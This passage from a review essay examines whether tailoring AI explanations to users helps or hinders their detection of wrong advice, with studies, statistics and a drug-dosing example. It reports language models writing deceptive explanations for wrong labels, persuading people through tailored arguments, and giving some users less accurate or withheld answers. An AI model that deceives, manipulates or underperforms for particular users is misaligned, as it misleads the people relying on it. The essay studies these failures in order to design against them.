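The second study tested a strategy that balanced each person's preferences against their performance. People made fewer mistakes with it than with explanations chosen at random or for preference alone. Random choice is a weak substitute for a group given mismatched explanations, because with three types it gives people their best one about a third of the time. The gain over random choice also may not have come from tailoring. Sentences worked best on average, so a system that learned to show everyone more of them would beat random choice. Silva and colleagues planned to compare the strategy with showing everyone sentences, but the contributions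 they list include gains only over the other two strategies.

These gains are reductions in total mistakes, which include both accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones. The task also made errors unusually easy to define, because each wrong suggestion came with a warning sign that participants had studied. The task therefore tested which format made a known sign easiest to notice, whereas a pharmacist looking at a wrong dose has no such list of signs.

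### Adapting to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason adapted explanations to the user's current trust in the AI system, which can change from one question to the next. Participants answered each of 30 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence and gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people chose between two answers to science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for artificial patient records. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time in its main version and 64% in an overconfident version, which only the lay people used.

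The researchers analysed cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Without adaptation, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In signal detection terms, changes in trust shifted their threshold for rejecting advice, and the explanations were meant to reverse that shift.

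When trust was 4 or lower, the system added a few sentences, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, supporting its answer. These reduced the rejection of correct advice at such moments by 13–31%, depending on the task. In a separate experiment, when trust was above 8, the system gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. Using both kinds in the same session gave better overall results than using either alone.

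The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 lay people in each group. At high trust, adaptation lowered the acceptance of wrong advice from 56.4% to 42.4%. At low trust, it lowered the rejection of correct advice from 65.1% to 44.4%. Across all these moments, the sum of the two error rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Since overreliance is 1 minus the detection rate:

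overreliance + false rejection rate = 1 − (detection rate − false rejection rate)

The gap between detection and false rejection therefore widened from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. This is better evidence of error detection than a fall in overreliance alone. Some of the widening could still come from very high or very low thresholds for rejecting advice moving towards the middle, even if sensitivity did not improve.

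The experiments also included groups that always saw an explanation, which is close to the generic condition. Supporting explanations on every question did not bring similar benefits, and they lowered the doctors' accuracy. But at low-trust moments, the group that always saw supporting explanations got the same kind of explanation as the adaptive group, so a better match at those moments can't explain why the adaptive group did better. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations had met many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. If so, part of the benefit came from showing explanations rarely. A group that saw explanations equally rarely, but at random moments, would help to separate the effect of rarity from the effect of matching explanations to trust. The experiments had no mismatched group, which would have received supporting explanations only when trust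 was high and counter-explanations only when it was low.

Delay may also have contributed. Participants who saw a supporting explanation could not give a final answer until 15 seconds after the advice. In another experiment, a 10-second pause when trust was high reduced overreliance without any explanation.

Another problem with comparing groups only at high-trust or low-trust moments is that the explanations can change later trust. People who still report high trust after several counter-explanations may differ from those who report high trust without having seen any. When the researchers counted all disagreements, at every level of trust, they still found smaller improvements in almost every case.

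The same user model would be hard to obtain in a working system, because the participants reported their trust after every question, knowing whether the AI had been right. A pharmacist may never learn whether a dose was the best one. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead tried to infer trust from the history of answers, their best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust. The results support adapting to trust when a system can measure it, but they don't show whether a novice and an expert with the same trust need different explanations.

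### Fitting the argument to the person

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues better isolates the effect of tailored content. Its 240 participants ranked the stocks of three pharmaceutical companies, discussed them with an AI system and ranked them again. The researchers gave the system one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of the participant's own choice. For half the participants, the system framed its arguments around their demographic background and values. This tailoring did not change the recommendation, the evidence or the course of the argument.

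Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the conversational style to people's personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by tailored arguments, but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

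The researchers had chosen stocks that were about equally good and spread all six rankings across the groups, so the extra movement cannot reflect better advice. Tailored arguments made people more willing to move towards whatever the AI recommended. Because no ranking was wrong, the study could not measure how often people detected errors. If tailored arguments are equally persuasive when the advice is wrong, they will increase overreliance unless they also help the reader find the mistake.

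### Tailored explanations in a tutoring system

Conati's group has studied personalised explanations in a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which a solution must satisfy a set of rules. The program gives students hints about using its tools and can explain why it chose each hint. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports that strong readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, while weaker readers showed the opposite trend. Students with low conscientiousness (roughly, self-discipline) learned more with explanations, but highly conscientious students learned more without them. The experiment compared giving explanations with giving none, so its results suggest which students to tailor explanations for but do not show whether tailoring helps.

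Bahel and colleagues tested tailoring on students with both low conscientiousness and a low need for cognition (little inclination towards demanding thinking). In the adapted version, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If students tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The control group had to click a button to see the same explanations.

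The 20 students analysed in the adapted group accessed more of the explanations than the 16 in the control group. After a few students with missing or extreme data were excluded, the adapted group looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the control group. The adapted group's learning gain was 0.7, where 1 is the maximum possible improvement, and the control group's was 0.2. That difference of 2.88 standard deviations is surprisingly large for a change in how a window opens, so the result needs replication with more students.

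Every participant had the two traits, so the experiment cannot show whether automatic opening suits these students in particular or would help everyone. The earlier results suggest that automatic opening might harm highly conscientious students, but testing this would require giving them the adapted version. The researchers also did not score how students responded to wrong hints. Greater attention might help students notice a bad hint, or it might make the hint more convincing. In the control group, the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages of the explanations learned very little.

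### Do personal characteristics matter enough?

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to check a classifier that had labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, which highlighted the ten words that most influenced the label. The researchers looked for links between people's characteristics and their engagement, trust, perceived understanding and actual understanding of the system.

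Nimmo and colleagues found very few links between people's characteristics and the four outcomes they measured. Older people and those who were more open to new ideas scored slightly lower on a test of actual understanding. Age and the five main personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, and each extra ten years of age was associated with a score about half a point lower out of 15. Gender and previous experience with AI had no significant effect on any outcome. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that researchers should question personalisation based on such fine-grained characteristics.

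This is a good reason to doubt that a personality questionnaire would make a useful user model. It is weaker evidence against tailoring in general, because people can score equally well with one explanation and still differ in which of two explanations would help them more. None of the four outcomes measured how often participants detected wrong outputs, and the sample had little range in expertise. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody rated their experience with AI above 6, and the researchers did not test knowledge of content moderation.

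Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) set out to check these findings with better measurements in *Explain it Like I'm Me*. They also had 149 participants, but they replaced the 10-question personality test with a 44-question one and tested people's knowledge of AI instead of relying only on self-ratings. Participants guessed whether each of eight people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered first alone and then with an AI prediction and a chart of the factors behind it. The AI was wrong in four of the eight cases.

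In simple statistical models, personal characteristics again showed almost no effect. The researchers then tried models that allowed for curved relationships and combinations of characteristics, and found several significant results. For example, people who knew more about AI showed less inappropriate reliance. Khadar and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with so many possible relationships, some would look significant by chance.

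Their measure of inappropriate reliance also combines two opposite errors, giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one and keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right. We therefore can't tell from the result whether people with more knowledge of AI caught more of its mistakes. As in the study by Nimmo and colleagues, everyone received the same kind of explanation, so neither experiment tested tailoring.

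Past behaviour may be a better basis for a user model than personality. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the study but correlated only marginally with personality traits. A system could estimate that rate from the user's earlier decisions if it later received data on which advice had been wrong.

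### Personalised models and the size of groups

Developers can also personalise the AI model itself by giving it details such as a patient's age or race. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, studied whether such details improve both the model's predictions and its explanations. They measured the benefit for each group as the generic model's error minus the personalised model's error. They judged an explanation by whether the features it marked as important were enough on their own to reproduce the model's prediction, and whether removing those features changed the prediction.

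Cornelis and colleagues proved that personalising a model need not improve both its accuracy and its explanations. In one example, a model detects pneumonia perfectly from chest x-ray findings. Adding the patient's white blood cell count cannot improve its accuracy, but the model now divides importance between the x-ray findings and the cell count, so the explanation is less clear about what drives the prediction. In other cases, personalisation improves explanations without changing accuracy, or improves them for one group and worsens them for another. However, in a simple model that adds up independent factors, if personalisation improves neither measure of explanation quality for a group, it does not improve prediction for that group either.

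They also added age and race to a model that predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. For non-white patients aged 18 to 45, the error rate rose by 2.2 percentage points, while one measure of explanation quality improved by 5.6 points. For white patients over 45, the error rate fell by 0.6 points and the same measure worsened by 2.3 points. Overall accuracy improved slightly, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these differences between groups.

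Even these differences may be due to chance, because personal attributes divide the data into small groups. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2^k groups. For yes-or-no predictions, Cornelis and colleagues derived the minimum number of people needed in each group:

m = ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

Here ε is the smallest benefit worth detecting in every group, and v is the acceptable probability that the test reaches the wrong conclusion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With v at 0.25 and ε at 5 percentage points, a test needs 880 people for one attribute (440 in each of two groups), about 2,580 for two attributes and about 7,040 for three. These are minimums, so a larger sample may still be too small.

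In the intensive-care example, the researchers wanted to detect a benefit of 0.2 percentage points in four groups. The formula gives a required sample of about 402,000 patients per group, but the smallest group had 696, so no test on those data could reliably show that personalisation helped every group.

These results are about the models and their explanations, and no human readers took part. But tailoring explanations divides users into groups in the same way. A developer who tailors to profession, experience and reading ability, with two levels of each, has eight groups to check.

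### Why two wrong items per person are too few

Another problem with experiments on error detection is that each participant usually sees little wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment, only two of each lay person's 12 images came with wrong advice, so an individual's detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Imagine an experiment with 240 people, half novices and half experts, who receive tailored, generic or mismatched explanations. Each of the six combinations has 40 people, who make 80 judgements of wrong advice between them. If the true detection rate is 50% and all judgements are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is:

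√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two versions among novices is √2 times as large, or about 7.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 15.5 points. If tailoring raised novices' detection rate from 50% to 60%, the experiment would probably not detect the increase. Testing whether tailoring helps novices more than experts would require comparing two such differences, and the margin would grow to about 22 points. With ten items of right advice per person, the margin for the difference in novices' acceptance of right advice would be about 7 points. The same experiment could therefore show clearly that tailoring increased acceptance of right advice but leave its effect on the detection of wrong advice uncertain.

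To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions among novices, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of novices needed for each version is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 / 2) / 0.10² ≈ 196

Filling all six combinations would take about 1,180 people. Detecting a 10-point difference between tailoring's effects on novices and on experts would take about 2,350.

These figures are optimistic because they treat a person's two judgements as independent. If some people consistently overrely on AI, the second judgement adds less information. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two judgements, the number needed for each version rises from 196 to about 235.

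Showing each person more wrong advice would help, but it would require either a longer session or a less accurate AI. If the AI is to stay right five times out of six, ten wrong items per person would require 60 items, and people may tire before the end. Khadar and colleagues made half of their eight items wrong, which gives four chances to catch an error in a short session. But users may quickly lose trust in an AI that is wrong half the time, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that people with low trust reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Their detection rate would then be a poor guide to how they would handle an AI that is usually right.

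## How tailoring can hide a fault from some users

Even if tailoring raised the average detection rate, it could make a particular fault very hard for some users to find, because their version of the explanation leaves out the part of the reasoning that contains it.

Tailoring can hide a fault from some users in four ways. The system may omit a faulty step because it classes the user as already knowing that step. It may drop a caveat to keep the explanation simple. It may classify the user wrongly and show the wrong version of the explanation. Or its developers may have optimised it to produce whatever explanation makes people accept the advice.

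### Leaving out a step the user supposedly knows

In the five-step justification of a vancomycin dose, the patient's version contained steps 2 and 3, and the pharmacist's contained steps 1, 4 and 5. Suppose the patient is a 40-year-old man who weighs 100 kg, but the dosing system fails to read his weight from the record and uses a default of 60 kg. A common formula uses creatinine, age, sex and weight to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and its result is proportional to weight. With the default weight, it gives about half the normal rate, which is the figure in step 2, instead of the roughly 80% it would give with his actual weight.

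The mistake makes the later figures wrong too. If the body clears the drug in proportion to the filtering rate, the usual 2,000 mg a day would give this man an exposure of about 480 mg·h/L, within the target of 400 to 600. The system predicts 800 for that dose and recommends 1,250 mg instead, which would give an exposure of about 300 and leave him with too little of the antibiotic.

A pharmacist who works with creatinine readings every day could recognise this fault, because they would expect a man of this size and age, with a reading of 150 µmol/L, to have a filtering rate well above half of normal. But the pharmacist's version of the explanation goes straight from the creatinine reading, which is correct, to the predicted exposure, which looks plausible for a patient with poor kidneys. The patient sees the faulty step but has no way of knowing whether "about half the normal rate" is right.

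The user model is correct that the pharmacist knows how to estimate a filtering rate, but that doesn't mean the pharmacist knows what rate this system calculated for this patient. An expert loses little when an explanation omits a general fact, such as that vancomycin leaves the body through the kidneys, because the expert already knows it. A rule that selects steps by complexity alone treats calculated values the same way, even though nobody can supply them from memory.

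Language models also seem to leave things out for people who claim expertise. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) sent six models four questions about giving up smoking. Each question began with a sentence or two introducing one of twelve invented users, such as an office manager with no medical background or a lung specialist who smoked in secret. The researchers counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained. These included nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms.

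Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of fact than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, averaging 2.74 for experts and 4.17 for novices. GPT-5.5 was the exception, averaging 4.92 for experts and 4.72 for novices. When asked simply how to quit, Claude Sonnet gave the lung specialist two of the seven kinds of fact and a 16-year-old novice three. Its answers varied little in length between users, so brevity is unlikely to explain the difference.

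The invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so Yousefi and colleagues do not attribute the gap to expertise alone. All the experts said they already knew the science or the drugs, which makes it more reasonable for the models to skip the basics. The researchers planted no errors, so their results show that models omit different things for different people, but not that the omissions hid a fault.

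### The chance of catching a fault

A simple model shows when an omission matters:

P(detect) = v·r + (1 − v)·b

Here v is the chance that the explanation shows the fault, r is the chance that the user recognises it when shown, and b is the chance that the user catches it some other way. A pharmacist who never sees step 2 might still notice that the dose looks low for such a large man, or recalculate the exposure. The table applies the model to the error in the filtering rate, using illustrative numbers that do not come from an experiment.

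| Reader and version | v | r | b | P(detect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, pharmacist's version | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Pharmacist, all five steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Pharmacist, patient's version | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Patient, patient's version | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% |

The explanation meant for the patient would best help the pharmacist catch this fault, but it would hide a fault in step 4 or 5.

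The pharmacist's r is lower with all five steps because people skim long explanations. The main reply to the worry about omission is that a full explanation shows every fault, but a reader who skims it may still miss one. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, displayed their explanations word by word to discourage skimming, though they did not measure how much people would otherwise have skipped. Liedeker and colleagues, cited in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), found that too much detail can overwhelm people, while too little can seem unhelpful or misleading.

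The model can compare the two risks. If the full version always shows the fault, its detection rate is simply r_full. The tailored version does better when:

v(r_tailored − b) > r_full − b

With b = 0.2, r_full = 0.5 and r_tailored = 0.9, tailoring improves detection only if the shorter version shows more than about 43% of the faults that occur (v > 0.3 / 0.7).

Suppose a fault is equally likely in each of the five steps. The pharmacist's version shows three of them, so v is 0.6 and the average detection rate is 62%, compared with 50% for the full version. But pharmacists using the tailored version detect 90% of faults in steps 1, 4 and 5 and only 20% of faults in steps 2 and 3. A developer who looked only at the average would approve a version with which pharmacists miss four out of five errors in the filtering rate.

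Faults are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If half of them were in step 2 and the rest were spread equally across the other four steps, v would fall to 0.375 and the pharmacist's detection rate to about 46%, slightly lower than with the full version. To work out v, a developer needs to know where the system tends to go wrong, and a user model doesn't contain that information.

The threshold also depends on how badly people skim. If r_full were 0.3, tailoring would work better whenever v exceeded about 0.14. If careful readers raised r_full to 0.8, v would have to exceed about 0.86. People who have another good way to catch faults lose less from an omission, so the threshold falls to 0.2 when b is 0.4 and r_full is back at 0.5.

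If readers skim long explanations, that is a reason to shorten them for everyone. A single three-step version would bring much of the same benefit, so tailoring adds something only if it chooses better steps for each reader. The model also does not count false rejections, so r would rise even if a shorter explanation only made pharmacists more suspicious of every dose.

### Simplifying away a caveat

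Caveats cover what the advice assumes and when it might not hold. A complete version of step 2 would include the caveat that the estimate assumes a body weight of 60 kg. A system writing for a patient would probably drop this caveat early because it adds little to a plain account of how kidneys clear a drug, even though the patient is the person most likely to know that the weight is wrong.

Novices often know things about their own case that an expert does not, such as their weight, a missed dose or a medicine they bought themselves. A simplified explanation can remove the only parts they can check. The patient's low r in the table therefore partly results from the simplification. If the sentence had included the weight, he might have caught the error more reliably than the pharmacist.

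Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, gives the example of explaining a complex model by approximating it with a decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions. An algorithm might produce a tree 40 levels deep, which designers consider too complex for people, so they remove everything below level 10. The questions near the top usually sort cases into large groups, and the deeper ones deal with smaller groups and exceptions, so the shortened tree may describe the model well for most patients and badly for unusual ones. If the model makes most of its mistakes on unusual patients, the explanation will be least accurate for the cases in which people most need to check the advice.

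Language models can lose a caveat when they put a technical explanation into plain words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on explanations by language models, cites Serafim and colleagues as noting that such rewriting can omit causal claims, read too much into them or invent them. Unlike a cut-off diagram, which looks incomplete, a fluent paragraph has no visible gap where the caveat used to be.

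In the smoking study, every model mentioned prescription quit-smoking drugs less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. This caution is partly justified because the drugs are not approved for adolescents in the United States. But Yousefi and colleagues point out that an answer can name a drug and explain why it isn't recommended at that age. Without that explanation, teenagers can't tell that the system has withheld an option because of their age, so they have no reason to ask a doctor about it. The researchers' automatic count treated recommendations and warnings alike, so it does not show how often the answers explained the restriction.

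### Misjudging the user

A system that infers expertise from one technical term, as in the earlier example, would give 6 of 30 experts the novice version. Suppose the fault is in step 4, which only the pharmacist's version shows. With the same illustrative numbers, the 24 experts who get the pharmacist's version catch the fault 90% of the time and the other 6 catch it 20% of the time, so the average is 76%. That is lower than the 90% they would reach if the system classified them all correctly, but higher than the 50% they would reach with the full explanation.

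However, the harm falls repeatedly on the same people. The system fails to recognise experts who don't use the expected term, perhaps because they write plainly or are working in a second language, and it will probably misjudge them in the next session too.

The same system gives 14 novices the expert version. It shows them a fault in step 4, but they are unlikely to recognise it, and the technical language may even reassure them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a non-expert may be convinced by an explanation with technical terms in which a doctor would see flawed reasoning or invented content. They give this as a reason to evaluate explanations with both experts and non-experts, but do not test the claim.

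### Optimising for acceptance

Herman distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations. In a descriptive strategy, the designer chooses a form, such as a decision tree, and finds the explanation of that form that most closely matches the model. In a persuasive strategy, the designer accepts a poorer match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or other characteristics. By this definition, an explanation can be persuasive even if nobody intends to manipulate the reader, as when a designer cuts a tree to ten levels so that a novice can follow it.

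The boundary between descriptive and persuasive explanations can separate two almost identical decision trees. Herman allows a limit on complexity to be part of the chosen form, so the most accurate tree with fewer than ten levels would be descriptive, whereas a deeper tree that has been cut down counts as persuasive. Error detection depends on how much the explanation departs from the model, and whether it does so where the model is wrong.

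Herman's main concern is that researchers reward persuasion when they score explanations by users' reactions. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations, so methods that echo what users already believe will get the best scores. Other researchers will then copy those methods, even though some of the users' beliefs are wrong.

To make this trade-off explicit, Herman suggests adding a term to the quantity that the explanation is designed to minimise:

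C × Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

For each case, y_user is the outcome that the user expects and y_expl is the outcome that the explanation implies. C is the user's conviction, from 0 to 1, meaning how strongly they trust their own judgement over the explanation. Herman does not specify the term that keeps the explanation close to the model. If it is also a squared difference, the best value for a single case is:

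y_expl = (y_model + C·y_user) / (1 + C)

Suppose the dosing model predicts an exposure of 800 and the pharmacist correctly expects 480. With C at 1, the explanation would imply 640. The gap that might have alerted the pharmacist would shrink from 320 to 160. It would shrink most for the people who trust their own judgement most, including some of the experts best placed to find the fault.

Naveed and colleagues fitted explanations to users' expectations. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews, and found that people look for things like personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotion. They then instructed language models to explain a classifier's labels in those terms. In a study with 166 participants, these explanations scored higher than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. These ratings do not measure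 whether people noticed when the classifier had mislabelled a review.

Naveed and colleagues criticise highlighted words because they often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to users. Their complaint about readability is fair, but a meaningless reason can be a useful warning. If a classifier labels a review fake because of the word "delivery", a reader may suspect that the label is wrong. Explaining the label by the review's lack of personal detail could remove that suspicion without making the label more reliable.

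Expertise does not reliably protect people from misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, found that such explanations could increase domain experts' trust in a faulty model.

### Experiments with deceptive and persuasive explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw a reason from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the label even when it was wrong.

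A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The label accounted for about 70% of the total effect in each case.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not preregistered this comparison. People's initial ratings may explain part of the difference. Someone who has already rated a true headline at 4.5 can hardly move towards an honest label, but can move a long way towards a deceptive one.

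The explanations were the same whatever the reader's expertise, so the experiment did not test tailoring. It does suggest that people use the details of an argument. When a deceptive explanation of a false headline was logically invalid (its conclusion did not follow from its claims), people believed the headline 0.35 points less than when the explanation was valid. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. If readers did notice the faulty reasoning, a simplified explanation that left it out could remove one of the few ways they have to resist the deception.

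People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants each made 20 judgements, either about whether a person in census data earned more than a certain amount or about whether a student would pass a course. They all saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right in roughly 67–76% of cases. For each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations within each group came from the same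 type of prompt and were not adjusted for expertise.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and sometimes more.

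Even a neutrally worded narrative made people agree with the AI more often, so a developer could not solve the problem just by telling a language model to avoid persuasive language. About 31% of people given neutral explanations made more accurate decisions than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction and 23% of those in the two persuasive groups combined. These differences were not significant.

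These findings fit *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), which earlier found that language models' explanations made wrong answers more convincing to human raters. In the detection model, persuasive text could lower r, because the fault looks like a sound reason, and b, because a reassured reader is less likely to check the advice elsewhere. If a tailored explanation reduced b from 0.2 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, it would have to show more than 50% of faults, instead of 43%, to beat the full version.

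### When the answer itself depends on the user

In the cases discussed so far, everyone receives the same advice and only the explanation varies. Language models may also give some users less accurate or less candid answers, depending on what those users say about themselves.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that models answered less accurately for users with less formal education or weaker English, and that accuracy fell most for users with both. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results may not describe current ones.

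In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions whose correct answer does not depend on who is asking. They put a short description of the user before each question and instructed the models to answer objectively. With three Claude models, they also varied the user's apparent reading level, authority and credulity. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude Sonnet 3.5, the most capable of the three, answered correctly.

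| Questions | No description | Advanced reader | Beginning reader | Sceptical user | Credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 31.5 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 53.2 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 41.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 54.7 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 92.3 |

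Beginning readers got fewer correct answers than advanced readers on all four question sets, but the difference was significant only for GPQA. The user's attitude mattered much more on two of the sets. Describing the user as either sceptical or credulous roughly halved accuracy on SimpleQA. The older Claude Sonnet 3 was more erratic, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 87.6% with no description of the user to 49.4% for credulous users.

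Users who claimed more authority did not consistently get more accurate answers. Claude Sonnet 3 answered more GPQA questions correctly for high-authority users than for low-authority ones (37.8% compared with 33.0%), but fewer PubMedQA questions (44.6% compared with 49.2%).

Some of the lost accuracy was visible to users. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something. For example, it told an orthodontist that it could not answer a question about a river because its knowledge was in dentistry. Such a refusal counts as a wrong answer, but the user knows to look elsewhere. A confident wrong answer or a missing fact gives no such warning, and accuracy figures do not separate these errors from refusals.

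Yousefi and colleagues found a similar mixture in newer models. All six sent novices to a doctor or another authority more often than they sent experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of answers to novices and 26% of answers to experts, and GPT-5.5 in 14% and 3%. Yousefi and colleagues treat these referrals as a way of avoiding the question. That may be true for a novice who wanted an answer, but a doctor might also catch an error in the AI's advice. Five of the models gave self-described experts fewer facts and fewer suggestions to consult someone who could supply them.

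These studies differ on which users are worse off. Less educated users got less accurate answers from older models, while self-described experts got less complete answers from newer models. The studies also measured different things, so a developer cannot use one study's results to infer which users of another system will miss a fault.

### Why users cannot easily compare notes

When everyone reads the same explanation, one person's discovery can help the others. If the patient asks why his weight is recorded as 60 kg, the pharmacist can find the same line and see how it affects the dose. With tailored versions, the patient's may leave out his weight, so he wouldn't know to ask about it, and the pharmacist's may leave out the filtering rate.

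The patient's and pharmacist's versions together contain all five steps. If the two people compared screens, they could reconstruct the whole argument, and the pharmacist would then see the faulty step. But each version looks complete on its own, so neither person has a reason to ask for the other's.

Tailoring can also make everyone in a profession more likely to miss the same fault. Suppose five pharmacists each review a patient whose dose is wrong because of the default weight. If each has an independent 50% chance of catching the fault with the full explanation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the pharmacist's version lowers each one's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one catches it falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A pharmacist who catches the fault will also find it harder to convince colleagues, because none of their screens show the step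 that went wrong.

Developers may have trouble connecting reports of the same fault. A patient might complain that his kidneys have always been healthy, while a pharmacist reports that a drug level came back lower than predicted. Both complaints come from the default weight, but they refer to different sentences in different explanations. Yousefi and colleagues could see that experts and novices got different facts by sending the same questions under twelve user descriptions, but a user who asks once sees only one answer.

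## Designs that keep errors visible to every user

A pharmacist cannot question the default weight of 60 kg if the explanation leaves it out. Showing the weight makes this possible, but the pharmacist still has to look at the figure, doubt it and act on the doubt. Some additions to an explanation make this easier, while others mainly make people accept more advice. A developer therefore has to weigh each design's effect when the advice is wrong against its drawbacks when the advice is correct. One way to help users check advice is to ask for their own answer first, as critics and the human-first order do. Other designs change what the explanation contains.

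### Mistakes that take little effort to spot

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is hard work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treated this as a choice between checking the advice and accepting it, based on the effort and reward of each. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as long as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations because many used such tasks.

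They tested the idea on mazes in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, and participants had to say which one the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's supposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

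The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Another group got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") and overrelied about as much as people with no explanation, whatever the maze size. The written directions also contained the faulty step, but people had to map each word onto the maze to find it.

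In an exploratory experiment, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed the wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if all 45 judgements were independent, a group with a true overreliance rate of 6% would accept no wrong suggestions about 6% of the time.

The highlighted path did not seem to reduce accuracy much when the advice was correct. In another exploratory analysis, it also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes. Since 12 of the 15 suggestions were correct, accuracy would probably have fallen if people had caught errors just by rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong.

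Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations that reveal errors. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, but the reasons given for a diagnosis or a dose rarely prove it correct. The simulated explanations also exposed every error, whereas the language-model text in the dermatology experiments supported whatever diagnosis the model was given. A system that can colour its own illegal move blue could also correct the move. A dosing program is a more realistic example. It cannot detect that 60 kg is wrong for this patient, but it can identify the figure as a default and could mark it as one.

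### Arguments for and against an answer

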